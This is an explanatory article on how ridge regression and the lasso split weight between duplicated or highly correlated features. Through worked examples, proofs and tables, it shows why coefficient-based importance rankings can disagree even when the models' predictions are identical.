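# How lasso and ridge regression split importance between identical features, and why attribution scores disagree

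## What does a coefficient say about a feature's importance?

Linear regression is a method for predicting a numerical outcome from a set of input columns, called features. It multiplies each feature by a number, the feature's coefficient, and adds up the results. With p features, the prediction ŷ for one row of data is

ŷ = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + bp·xp

where b0, the intercept, is a constant that belongs to no feature.

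People fit linear models to make predictions and to find out which features matter. They usually judge a feature's importance by the size of its coefficient, which is a problem when features overlap. If a dataset contains the same column twice, the predictions depend only on the sum of the two coefficients, so the data don't determine how to divide that sum between the copies. Ridge regression and the lasso, two widely used variants of linear regression, divide it by different rules. They can therefore make the same predictions but rank the features differently.

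### Reading coefficients as importance

The standard way to choose coefficients is least squares, which minimizes the sum over all rows of the squared error (y − ŷ)², where y is the actual outcome and ŷ is the prediction. Each coefficient is the change in the prediction when its feature (x1 for b1) rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same. A feature with a coefficient of zero has no effect on the prediction. One might therefore rank features by the absolute size of their coefficients.

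The size of a coefficient depends on the feature's unit, so comparing raw coefficients can mislead. A distance has a coefficient a thousand times larger in kilometres than in metres. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from the developers of the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example using wage data from 1985. Union membership appears to matter most when judged by the raw coefficients, but it takes only the values 0 and 1, while ages spread over decades. Age, experience and education have the most influence on the model once the tutorial multiplies each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation.

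Standardising the features in advance has the same effect. This means subtracting each feature's mean from its values and dividing the results by its standard deviation, so that the new column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The feature's coefficient is then the change in the prediction per standard deviation of the feature, whatever the original unit. If the outcome also has mean 0, the intercept is 0 and can be left out of the formula.

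When features are standardised, many researchers use the coefficient itself as an attribution score, a number for how much a feature matters. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a simple measure of feature importance in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, then show where it fails. The physics paper *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) describes the connection that coefficients make between features and outcome as "direct and mechanistic".

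Even without duplicated columns, coefficients are a limited measure of importance. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) says that coefficients and t-statistics (a t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error) summarise a variable's influence well when the problem has no interactions or higher-order effects. The paper also separates a variable's importance to a given model from its importance to the prediction task. These can differ greatly when columns are duplicated. A model may put all its weight on one copy, even though the task doesn't require that copy because the other can replace it.

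### Ridge regression and the lasso

Both methods add a penalty on large coefficients to the least-squares criterion. Write n for the number of rows, and assume standardised features and an outcome with mean 0. The lasso chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ₁ Σ |bⱼ|

and ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (λ₂/2) Σ bⱼ²

In each line the left-hand sum runs over rows and the right-hand sum over features. The analyst sets λ₁ or λ₂. Setting it to zero removes the penalty and gives ordinary least squares, while larger values pull the coefficients toward zero. Statisticians call the sum of absolute values the L1 penalty and the sum of squares the L2 penalty.

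Software does not always follow this convention, which matters when reproducing results. scikit-learn's *Linear Models* guide defines the lasso exactly as above but leaves the factor 1/2n out of ridge regression, so its ridge penalty setting equals n times λ₂. With four rows, λ₂ = 0.5 corresponds to a scikit-learn setting of 2. The documentation of glmnet, an R package by Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and others, gives both penalties in the form used here. It also advises standardising the outcome before comparing results with other software.

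Standardising features matters in lasso and ridge regression because the penalty depends on the features' units. A distance in kilometres needs a coefficient a thousand times larger than the same distance in metres to have the same effect on the prediction, so it incurs a larger penalty. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) warns that the lasso, like ridge regression, is not invariant to linear transformations of the features.

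Ridge regression predates lasso and was developed to stabilize coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, observed that when features are strongly correlated, least-squares coefficients tend to be too large and sensitive to errors in the data. The estimates often made no sense given the physics, chemistry or engineering behind the data. Their method adds a little bias to greatly reduce variance. Their original theory assumed that no feature was an exact linear combination of the others, which rules out exact copies, but the ridge formula still works for them.

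Robert Tibshirani wanted the lasso to produce models that people could interpret, as well as accurate predictions. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996), he complained that ridge regression leaves every feature in the model. The lasso's L1 penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so it selects features as well as shrinking their coefficients. (The name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator".) This selection makes it easy to read more into a coefficient than its size, and to treat the dropped features as unimportant.

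### Four rows with a duplicated feature

The problem appears in a dataset small enough to check by hand. Let z and w each take the values +1 and −1, in all four combinations, and let y = 3z + 2w with no noise. Suppose the dataset contains z twice, as features x1 and x2.

| Row | x1 (= z) | x2 (= z) | w | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 5 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
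| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 |

Every feature already has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and y has mean 0, so the model needs no intercept. The features z and w are uncorrelated, because their products in the four rows (+1, −1, −1, +1) sum to zero.

The model is ŷ = b1·x1 + b2·x2 + b3·w. Since x1 and x2 both equal z, this is the same as ŷ = (b1 + b2)·z + b3·w. Write s for the sum b1 + b2. The error in any row is then (3 − s)·z + (2 − b3)·w. Square it and add up the four rows: z² and w² are always 1, the cross terms cancel, and what remains is

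Σ (y − ŷ)² = 4(3 − s)² + 4(2 − b3)²

This is zero when s = 3 and b3 = 2, and positive otherwise. Least squares therefore sets the coefficient of w to 2 and the sum of the copies' coefficients to 3. It doesn't determine b1 and b2 separately, because they affect the error only through their sum. Adding any number to b1 and subtracting it from b2 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the pairs (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (5, −2) all fit perfectly. In row 1, they give 3 + 0 + 2, 1.5 + 1.5 + 2 and 5 − 2 + 2, which all equal 5.

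A larger dataset would not help, because every new row with x1 = x2 has the same property. NYU's machine-learning lecture slides *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net* (2023) give the example of a single feature whose coefficient is 4. After the feature is duplicated, any two weights that sum to 4 fit equally well, including −1 and 5.

The usual formula for the least-squares coefficients requires the inverse of the features' correlation matrix. For x1, x2 and w, that matrix has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two rows are identical, so the matrix has no inverse. Sharma and colleagues show that, in general, the matrix has an inverse only if the features are linearly independent, and that otherwise the data do not determine unique least-squares coefficients.

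The data don't determine even the sign of a coefficient. The coefficient of x2 is 1.5 in one perfect fit and −2 in another. In *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, Ryan Tibshirani (2012) points out that whenever least squares lacks a unique solution, some variable has a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative one in another, and he considers the estimates generally impossible to interpret for that reason. The usual interpretation of a coefficient also fails. The coefficient of x1 is normally the change in the prediction when x1 rises by one unit and x2 stays fixed, but in these data x2 changes whenever x1 does.

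An analyst may not notice any of this, because the software returns a single answer. The scikit-learn guide illustrates ordinary least squares with two identical columns (0, 1, 2) and the outcomes 0, 1, 2. The fitted coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, but (1, 0) fits those three rows just as well. Among all the perfect fits, the routine picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. On the four rows above, it would return (1.5, 1.5, 2). The coefficients of x1 and x2 are equal there because of this tie-breaking rule, so the equal split is not a finding about those features.

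### Copies and highly correlated features

Collinearity is a linear relation among features. The relation is exact between copies and approximate between highly correlated features. When it is approximate, least squares has a unique solution, which it lacks for copies, but that solution is unstable. If x2 differs from x1 in even one row, one division of the weight fits the data better than the others. That division depends entirely on the rows where the two features differ, so a little noise in those rows can change it greatly.

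The variance inflation factor measures this instability. It is the factor by which collinearity multiplies the variance of a feature's coefficient, and it equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. For two features, it is about 5 when their correlation is 0.9, about 50 at 0.99 and about 500 at 0.999, and it grows without bound as the correlation approaches 1. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 10 indicates severe collinearity.

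Sharma and colleagues examined 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features, many of them slightly different averages of the same physical quantity. One feature, a weighted mean of atomic radius, had an inflation factor of around 10,000 and yet one of the largest least-squares coefficients. The mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass, which are nearly the same, received coefficients of opposite sign. With 200 rows per feature instead of 10, the coefficients varied much less from sample to sample, but the signs remained opposite. More data can therefore give precise coefficients for near-copies, though never for exact copies, but even precise coefficients may be poor measures of importance.

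Features unrelated to the outcome can get nonzero coefficients in the same way. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) discusses a simulation by Ewald and colleagues in which two unimportant features were almost identical. The fitted model included 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. These terms nearly cancel in every prediction, but ranking features by the absolute size of their coefficients would place both above any feature with a coefficient of 0.3.

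Exact copies mostly come from the way people record and assemble data. Ryan Tibshirani shows that when feature values come from a continuous probability distribution, the lasso has a unique solution with probability one. It can have more than one only when some columns are discrete or were processed after measurement. Such columns are fairly common. A table may hold a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and standardisation makes the two columns identical by removing the differences in offset and scale. A merge of billing and support records can include each customer's age twice, under different names.

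Categories can also produce duplicate columns. Analysts often turn a category into one 0/1 column per value, so a table that lists both the name and the code of a country gets two identical columns for every country. A yes/no category gives two columns that, after standardisation, are −1 times each other. Least squares then determines only the difference between their coefficients, whereas for identical columns it determines only the sum. The scikit-learn wage tutorial avoids this by dropping one column from each yes/no pair.

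Suppose two analysts model the four rows without knowing that x1 and x2 are the same column. One obtains the coefficients (3, 0, 2) and reports that x1 matters most, w comes next and x2 is irrelevant. The other obtains (1.5, 1.5, 2) and reports that w matters most, with x1 and x2 tied behind it. Their models make the same predictions on all four rows and would do so on any new row in which x1 equals x2. Under a light penalty, ridge regression gives coefficients close to (1.5, 1.5, 2) because it splits the weight equally between x1 and x2. The lasso may give coefficients close to either set, because its objective has the same value for every same-sign split of that weight.

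## How does ridge regression divide weight between copies?

Ridge regression gives identical features identical coefficients at any positive penalty strength. The fit to the data depends only on the sum of the copies' coefficients, so the penalty alone determines how that sum is divided. The L2 penalty is smallest when the shares are equal.

### Two proofs of the equal split

Suppose the copies x1 and x2 carry a total weight of s = b1 + b2. Their part of the penalty depends on b1² + b2², and for any two numbers

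b1² + b2² = s²/2 + (b1 − b2)²/2

With s fixed, the first term on the right is constant. The second is zero when b1 = b2 and positive otherwise, so the equal split has the smallest sum of squares. For a total of 3, the pair (5, −2) has a sum of squares of 29, (3, 0) has 9, (1, 2) has 5 and (1.5, 1.5) has 4.5. The NYU slides make the same comparison for a total of 4, where the sum of squares falls from 16 for (4, 0) to 8 for (2, 2).

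*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) gives a more general proof. Its Lemma 2(a) covers every strictly convex penalty, meaning any penalty whose value midway between two different points is always lower than the average of its values at those points. The square is an example. Its value midway between 0 and 2 is 1, while the average of 0² and 2² is 2.

Suppose a solution had b1 ≠ b2. Swapping the two coefficients would leave every prediction unchanged, because the columns are identical, and would leave the penalty unchanged too. Midway between the original solution and the swapped one, both coefficients equal (b1 + b2)/2. The predictions there are the same, but the penalty is lower because it is strictly convex. The original solution therefore wasn't the minimum, so the coefficients must be equal.

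The lemma also requires the penalty to treat both copies the same way, a condition that Zou and Hastie leave out. For example, the penalty b1² + 4b2² is strictly convex, but it puts four fifths of the weight on x1. This can matter in practice because some software allows a different penalty for each feature.

With that condition, the lemma also applies to penalties other than ridge's, such as the sum of |bⱼ|^1.5 and the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. The argument also works for any measure of error that depends only on the predictions, such as the one in logistic regression. The argument fails for the lasso because the L1 penalty is convex but not strictly convex, so moving to the midpoint may leave the penalty unchanged.

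### The total weight depends on the number of copies

The equal split determines each copy's share but not the total. In the four-row example, with m copies of z, each copy has the coefficient s/m and their squares add up to s²/m. The part of the ridge objective that involves z is then

½(3 − s)² + (λ₂/2)·s²/m

Setting its derivative to zero gives 3 − s = λ₂s/m, so

s = 3/(1 + λ₂/m)

and each copy gets 1/m of this. The coefficient of w is 2/(1 + λ₂) for any m, because w is uncorrelated with z. With λ₂ = 0.1 (a scikit-learn setting of 0.4 for four rows), the coefficients are:

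| Copies of z | Coefficient of each copy | Total for z | Coefficient of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.727 | 2.727 | 1.818 |
| 2 | 1.429 | 2.857 | 1.818 |
| 5 | 0.588 | 2.941 | 1.818 |
| 10 | 0.297 | 2.970 | 1.818 |

The *Weatherwax Epstein Hastie Solution Manual*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, shows that when a single feature x is entered m times, each copy gets a weight of Σxy/(mΣx² + λ), where λ equals nλ₂ in the notation used here. For two copies in the four-row example, this is 12/(8 + 0.4), or 1.429 again.

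A single copy of z has a larger coefficient than w, but adding a second copy makes w's coefficient the largest. With ten copies, each one looks minor beside w, although their combined weight is slightly greater than that of the single copy.

Adding a copy of z also changes the predictions. A total weight of s adds λ₂s²/2 to the objective when one column carries it, but only λ₂s²/4 when two columns split it equally. The copy contains no new information about the outcome, but adding it has the same effect as halving the penalty on z and leaving the penalty on w unchanged, so ridge regression shrinks the total weight on z less. In row 1, where y is 5, the prediction rises from 4.545 to 4.675.

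At a fixed penalty, ridge gives identical columns equal coefficients that add up to more than the coefficient a single column would get, 2.857 instead of 2.727 in this example. Hastie (2020) correctly writes in *Ridge Regularization* that the coefficients are equal, but also that they add up to the single-column coefficient. The totals match only if the penalty on the copies grows in proportion to their number, though they are close when the penalty is very light.

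Kremers (2024), in *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability*, shows the effect in simulated data with 100 rows and 15 features. The first feature had a ridge coefficient of 0.561. After Kremers added a copy of it, the two columns had coefficients of 0.345 each, for a total of 0.690. The old and new ridge predictions had a correlation of 0.989, while the lasso's predictions hardly changed. Kremers used cross-validation (testing on held-out rows) to choose the penalty for each fit, so the comparison isn't quite at a fixed penalty. The coefficients of the next eight features fell by 11 to 18 percent, which suggests that the second fit had a heavier penalty. At the original penalty, the total for the copies would probably have risen further.

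### Copies in different units

Two columns can hold the same quantity in different units. Suppose x2 = k·x1, so that the predictions depend on b1 + k·b2. Write t for this combined weight. For a given t, the sum b1² + b2² is smallest when

b1 = t/(1 + k²) and b2 = k·t/(1 + k²)

Ridge regression gives each column a coefficient proportional to its scale. If x2 is twice x1, as in an example in the NYU slides, b2 is twice b1. The column with the larger values gets more weight because a smaller coefficient on it has the same effect.

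The imbalance is greater in the predictions than in the coefficients. The larger column has both larger values and a larger coefficient, so it contributes k² times as much as the other column. For example, a change of one degree Celsius is a change of 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit. In the earlier table with both temperature columns, the Fahrenheit column gets a coefficient 1.8 times as large without standardisation, and accounts for about 76% of temperature's effect on the predictions.

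Standardising makes k equal to 1 and restores the equal split. If the columns are opposites, like the two columns for a yes/no category, k is −1 and the coefficients have equal size and opposite signs.

### Near-copies

For features that are highly correlated but not identical, ridge regression gives similar coefficients instead of equal ones. Take a model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ, and standardise the outcome too. Let c1 and c2 be the correlations of x1 and x2 with the outcome. Setting the derivatives of the ridge objective to zero gives

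(1 + λ₂)·b1 + ρ·b2 = c1

ρ·b1 + (1 + λ₂)·b2 = c2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the gap between the coefficients, and adding them gives the total:

b1 − b2 = (c1 − c2)/(1 − ρ + λ₂)

b1 + b2 = (c1 + c2)/(1 + ρ + λ₂)

In least squares, the denominator of the gap between the two weights is 1 − ρ, which is close to zero for near-copies, so the weights are very unstable. The ridge penalty keeps the denominator from falling below λ₂, so the gap can't exceed |c1 − c2|/λ₂.

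Suppose ρ = 0.99, c1 = 0.90 and c2 = 0.89. For several penalties, the table gives the coefficients and the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains.

| λ₂ | b1 | b2 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 0.95 | −0.05 | 81.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 80.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 80.4% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 71.5% |

Least squares gives almost all the weight to x1 and a negative coefficient to x2 because two correlations differ by 0.01. If sampling noise reversed that difference, the two least-squares coefficients would swap. The ridge coefficients at λ₂ = 0.1 would also swap, but they would change only from 0.47 and 0.38 to 0.38 and 0.47.

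Across the first three rows, the variance explained falls by less than one percentage point while b1 halves and b2 changes sign, so even a stable ridge coefficient needs careful interpretation. Sharma and colleagues point out that in ridge regression generally, the pattern of weights can depend strongly on the penalty even when predictive performance barely changes. They argue that the penalty that predicts best isn't necessarily best for interpretation. An analyst who chooses λ₂ by predictive accuracy has little basis for preferring 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.47 and 0.38.

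Zou and Hastie call the tendency of highly correlated features to get nearly equal coefficients, or nearly opposite ones if the correlation is negative, the grouping effect. Their Theorem 1 puts a limit on the gap when the model contains any number of other features. It assumes an outcome with mean 0, standardised features, a positive λ₂ and two coefficients of the same sign. In the notation used here, which is also that of Breheny's lecture slides *Stability and the elastic net*, the bound is

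|b1 − b2| ≤ σ·√(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. (Zou and Hastie state the theorem with a larger quantity in place of σ, but their proof gives this tighter version.)

The proof starts from the same subtraction as before. With other features in the model, it gives

λ₂(b1 − b2) = (1/n) Σ (x1 − x2)(y − ŷ)

The typical size (root mean square) of x1 − x2 is √(2(1 − ρ)). The typical size of the errors is at most σ, because setting every coefficient to zero gives errors of size σ and no penalty. The average of a product can't exceed the product of the typical sizes, which gives the bound. Zou and Hastie assume the two coefficients have the same sign so that the elastic net's L1 terms cancel in the subtraction. Ridge regression has no L1 terms, so the bound holds whatever the signs.

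The bound is loose. In the example above with λ₂ = 0.1, it allows a gap of 1.41, while the actual gap is 0.09. But the bound shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1, so the weights of near-copies approach the equal split that exact copies get.

### Equal coefficients are not evidence of equal importance

The equal split comes from the penalty. Suppose only x1 affects the outcome in the four-row example, and x2 is a copy someone made for another purpose. The four rows would be the same as if both columns mattered, so ridge regression would still give each column a weight of 1.429.

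In the Bayesian interpretation of ridge regression, the equal split between copies comes from the starting assumptions rather than the data. Hastie explains that if the errors are normally distributed and each coefficient starts with the same independent normal distribution around zero, the ridge coefficients are the average of the posterior distribution. The posterior is the range of plausible coefficients after seeing the data. Under those assumptions, the difference b1 − b2 also starts with an average of zero. The data carry no information about that difference, so its distribution doesn't change and the ridge estimate of b1 − b2 is zero.

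For near-copies, the assumption behind the equal split is often sensible but can be wrong. Breheny gives the example of two nearby genetic variants that people usually inherit together, one harmless and the other highly damaging. Ridge-type penalties would give them similar coefficients. Breheny considers this a reasonable compromise because it is often hard to tell which variant is responsible, but the similar coefficients don't show that both variants are harmful.

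Spreading the weight can still improve predictions. In an example from the NYU slides, three measurements of one quantity have independent errors of variance 1. Their average has an error variance of 1/3, so using all three is better than picking one. Exact copies share the same errors, so averaging them does not reduce the error. Breheny also ran simulations with 50 rows and 100 features, five of which affected the outcome equally. When correlations were high, the elastic net estimated the coefficients more accurately than the lasso. Its advantage was much larger when the five relevant features were correlated only with one another, so that correlated features had equal effects.

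*A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) fits ridge regression to results on benchmark tasks, many of them redundant or strongly correlated, and uses the coefficients as importance weights for the selected tasks in a weighted proxy score. The equal split does little harm to this score, because two near-duplicate tasks together carry about the weight that one would carry alone. It matters more for a ranking of the tasks, where each near-duplicate would appear about half as important as it would without the other.

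## How does the lasso divide weight between copies?

The lasso determines the total weight on identical features but not how they share it. Every division of the total is an equally good solution, as long as no two copies have coefficients of opposite sign (Zou and Hastie, Lemma 2(b)). When software reports one nonzero copy and one zero, the fitting algorithm produced that split. Many descriptions of the method suggest that the lasso itself selects one feature. Zou and Hastie write in their introduction that, given a group of highly correlated features, the lasso tends to select one "and does not care which one is selected", which is less accurate for exact copies than their lemma.

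### Every same-sign division is a solution

In the four-row example, the lasso objective is

½(3 − s)² + ½(2 − b3)² + λ₁(|b1| + |b2| + |b3|)

where s is again b1 + b2. For a given s, the sum |b1| + |b2| is never less than |s|. It equals |s| when the two coefficients have the same sign or one of them is zero, and exceeds it otherwise. For a total of 2.9, the pairs (2.9, 0), (2, 0.9) and (1.45, 1.45) all have an absolute sum of 2.9, while (4, −1.1) has 5.1.

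The best total therefore minimises ½(3 − s)² + λ₁s, which gives s = 3 − λ₁. Similarly, b3 = 2 − λ₁. At λ₁ = 0.1, the copies share a total weight of 2.9 and w gets 1.9. The objective is 0.49 for every division of the 2.9 between the copies that gives them weights of the same sign.

Lemma 2(b) applies to any dataset with two identical features. Their lasso coefficients never have opposite signs, because moving both toward zero by the same amount would lower the penalty without changing the predictions. Given one solution, assigning any fraction of the combined weight to the first copy and the rest to the second also gives a solution.

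In the lasso, unlike in ridge regression, the total weight on z does not depend on the number of copies. Ten copies of z with positive coefficients adding up to 2.9 incur the same L1 penalty as one column with a coefficient of 2.9. Adding a duplicate therefore doesn't reduce the penalty for a given total weight on z, and the prediction for row 1 stays at 4.8 however many copies the dataset contains. This fits Kremers's finding that duplicating a feature hardly changed the lasso's predictions.

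The usual picture of the lasso also explains the tie. In his 1996 paper, Robert Tibshirani drew the pairs (b1, b2) that satisfy |b1| + |b2| ≤ t as a diamond, and the pairs with equal squared error as ellipses around the least-squares solution. The lasso solution is where the growing ellipses first touch the diamond, often at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. For copies, the ellipses become parallel straight lines, b1 + b2 = constant, with the same slope as one edge of the diamond. The first line to reach the diamond touches that whole edge, so every point on the edge is equally good, including the two ends, where one copy has all the weight. In ridge regression, the diamond becomes a circle, which the line touches only where the two coefficients are equal.

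### The fitting algorithm determines the division

scikit-learn fits the lasso by coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time and repeats until the values settle. To update a standardised feature, it computes the errors the model would make without that feature, averages their product with the feature, and moves the result toward zero by λ₁. If the result is smaller than λ₁ in size, the coefficient becomes zero. Statisticians call this last operation soft-thresholding.

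Starting from zero at λ₁ = 0.1, the first pass over the four rows goes as follows.

1. For x1, the errors are simply y. Their average product with x1 is (5 + 1 + 1 + 5)/4 = 3, so b1 becomes 2.9.
2. For x2, the errors are now y − 2.9z = 0.1z + 2w. Their average product with x2 is 0.1, so b2 becomes 0.
3. For w, the average product is 2, so b3 becomes 1.9.

A second pass doesn't change the weights, so the algorithm stops at (2.9, 0, 1.9). If x2 were the first column of the table, x2 would get 2.9 and x1 would get 0.

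The documentation page for scikit-learn's *Lasso* gives an example. It fits the lasso at λ₁ = 0.1 to the three rows for which the library's least-squares routine returned 0.5 and 0.5, and the coefficients are 0.85 and 0. The pair (0.425, 0.425) would give the same value of the lasso objective. The two columns are equally redundant, though a reader comparing the examples might conclude that only the second is. The solver updates the columns in order by default, but it can also update them in random order, in which case the random seed may determine which copy gets the weight.

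Coordinate descent can give weight to both copies, even when it starts from zero. Suppose z and w have a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0, y is still 3z + 2w, and the columns are in the order x1, w, x2. On the first pass, x1 gets 1.9 and w gets 1.35. Because w and z are negatively correlated, adding w leaves more of z's effect to explain. The average product for x2 is 0.775, well above λ₁, so x2 gets 0.675. Further passes converge to 1.9 for x1, 0.9 for x2 and 1.8 for w. If the two copies were next to each other, the same algorithm would give 2.8 to the first and 0 to the second.

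The split also depends on the coefficients' starting values, which scikit-learn lets users supply or carry over from an earlier fit. In the original four rows, if x2's coefficient starts at 1 and the others start at zero, the first update gives x1 the remaining 1.9 and x2 stays at 1.

Other algorithms divide the weight equally. FISTA, a common gradient-based solver, adjusts all coefficients in the same step. Copies that start with equal coefficients get equal adjustments, so they finish equal.

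The LARS algorithm (least angle regression) computes lasso solutions for all penalty strengths, starting from a penalty so heavy that every coefficient is zero. As λ₁ falls, a feature joins the model when its average product with the errors equals λ₁ in size. In the four-row example, both copies join at λ₁ = 3, and w follows at λ₁ = 2. The original algorithm assumes that the features in the model are linearly independent. Copies are not, and Ryan Tibshirani points out that the algorithm can go wrong as a result. His extended version works for any dataset and returns the lasso solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients (the least L2 norm), which for copies is the equal split.

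| Algorithm at λ₁ = 0.1 | x1 | x2 | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent from zero, x1 first | 2.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Coordinate descent from zero, x2 first | 0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Coordinate descent with x2 starting at 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Coordinate descent from the ridge solution at λ₂ = 0.1 | 1.471 | 1.429 | 1.9 |
| FISTA from zero | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.9 |
| Extended LARS | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.9 |

Every row of the table is an exact solution of the same problem. The lecture slides *Lasso vs. Ridge*, from the course Introduction to Machine Learning, explain that the lasso's choice among correlated features in general follows from the data, the optimisation method and settings such as the starting values, though it can look random.

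The equal split is also the limit of the elastic net solution as the ridge penalty λ₂ approaches zero. In the four-row example, the elastic net gives each copy a coefficient of half of (3 − λ₁)/(1 + λ₂/2). At λ₁ = 0.1, this is 1.381 for λ₂ = 0.1, 1.443 for λ₂ = 0.01 and 1.449 for λ₂ = 0.001, approaching 1.45. Tibshirani proves that, for almost every outcome, the elastic net solution tends to the extended LARS solution as λ₂ approaches zero. At λ₂ = 0, all the other same-sign divisions are also solutions.

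### Bounds on each coefficient

Different algorithms can disagree about which features a lasso model uses at all. Tibshirani gives an example with 5 rows and 10 features. He drew the first three features at random, set the fourth equal to the average of the second and third, and made the other six uncorrelated with these four. The outcome was −x1 + x2 + x3. At the same penalty, two algorithms gave these coefficients:

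| Feature | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | −0.893 | −0.893 |
| x2 | 0.620 | 0.869 |
| x3 | 0.375 | 0.624 |
| x4 | 0.497 | 0 |
| x5 to x10 | 0 | 0 |

The second solution moves x4's weight of 0.497 to x2 and x3, split equally. Because x4 is their average, this changes neither the predictions nor the sum of absolute coefficients. An analyst would report that x4 matters after using the first algorithm, but that it doesn't after using the second.

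Tibshirani's remedy is to compute the range of each coefficient over all lasso solutions. His method can start from any one solution, because all of them make the same predictions on the data. Those predictions determine which features can have nonzero coefficients and what sign each must have. For each such feature, the method then finds the smallest and largest coefficients compatible with those predictions and signs. Each search is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly.

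For the four rows at λ₁ = 0.1, the constraints are b1 + b2 = 2.9, b3 = 1.9 and no negative coefficients. The coefficient on each copy can therefore be anything from 0 to 2.9, while the coefficient on w is always 1.9. Tibshirani calls a feature dispensable if some solution leaves it out, so x1 and x2 are each dispensable and w is indispensable. No solution leaves out both x1 and x2, because their coefficients must add up to 2.9.

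A feature can be indispensable to the lasso even if it is an exact linear function of other features. In the 10-feature example, x2 is an exact linear function of x3 and x4, but its coefficient ranges from 0.246 to 0.869 and so never reaches 0. The coefficient of x3 ranges from 0 to 0.623 and that of x4 from 0 to 1.247, so both are dispensable. Reducing the weight on x2 requires taking equal amounts from x2 and x3 and adding the sum to x4. The weight on x3 reaches 0 when x2 still has 0.246, and any further shift would make x3's coefficient negative and raise the penalty.

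Tibshirani proves that when there are more features than rows, there is always a lasso solution that selects at most as many features as there are rows. He says that other authors have misquoted this result as applying to every solution, and Zou and Hastie state the limit without distinguishing between solutions. The equal split in the four-row example exceeds the limit, because it uses all six features (the five copies of z, and w). Tibshirani adds that, to his knowledge, standard solvers such as coordinate descent do not consistently find the solutions with independent features. The earlier example with x1 at 1.9 and x2 at 0.9 is one such case.

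Exact copies are the simplest case of a more general condition for ties. The lasso can have several solutions only if, after we flip the sign of any feature with a negative coefficient, one feature is a weighted sum of others with weights that add up to 1. A copy has a weight of 1 on the other copy, and x4 has weights of ½ and ½. Standardising usually breaks ties like the one involving x4, because it rescales x4 and the weights no longer add up to 1. Copies stay tied because standardising leaves them identical.

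Ties need not be rare when the columns allow them. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives a two-feature example that has infinitely many solutions whenever the outcome is greater than 1 in absolute value. For a standard normal outcome, this happens about 32% of the time. In the four-row example, the copies are tied at every penalty below λ₁ = 3, where both coefficients reach zero.

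### Near-copies

If the features are drawn from a continuous distribution, the condition for ties holds with probability zero, so the lasso solution is almost surely unique. Near-copies therefore have a single lasso solution, but small changes in the data can change it greatly.

Take the two-feature model from the ridge section again, with correlation ρ between the features and correlations c1 and c2 with the outcome. If both lasso coefficients are positive, setting the derivatives of the objective to zero gives

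b1 + ρ·b2 = c1 − λ₁

ρ·b1 + b2 = c2 − λ₁

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the penalty:

b1 − b2 = (c1 − c2)/(1 − ρ)

While both coefficients are positive, the lasso leaves the same gap between them as least squares, whereas ridge regression reduces the gap by adding λ₂ to the denominator. Robert Tibshirani's two-feature formula shows that when both least-squares coefficients are positive, the lasso subtracts the same amount from each until the smaller one reaches zero. He illustrated this with 100 simulated points from y = 6x1 + 3x2, with correlations between x1 and x2 from 0 to 0.90. As the penalty grew, the lasso coefficients followed the same path at every correlation, staying 3 apart until the x2 coefficient reached zero, while the ridge path was different at each correlation.

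Solving the two equations for b2 shows when the weaker feature enters. With c1 larger than c2, the coefficient b2 is positive only if

λ₁ < (c2 − ρ·c1)/(1 − ρ)

For the near-copies in the ridge section, with ρ = 0.99, c1 = 0.90 and c2 = 0.89, the right-hand side is −0.1. No penalty is below that, so x2 never gets a positive coefficient. At λ₁ = 0.1, x1 gets 0.80 and x2 gets 0. (Below a penalty of about 0.0005, x2 has a small negative coefficient, as it does in least squares.)

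The next table keeps ρ = 0.99, c1 = 0.90 and λ₁ = 0.1 but varies c2.

| c2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.890 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.895 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.900 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.905 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.910 | 0 | 0.81 |

A change of 0.02 in one correlation moves all the weight from x1 to x2. With 40 rows and correlations like these, the standard error of c1 − c2 is about 0.01, so a new sample could easily reverse the result. Making the copies closer doesn't help, because at ρ = 0.9999, a difference of 0.0001 between c1 and c2 is enough to give x1 all the weight. Zou and Hastie note that, in general, the gap between two lasso coefficients depends on how the outcome relates to x1 − x2 and need not shrink as ρ approaches 1.

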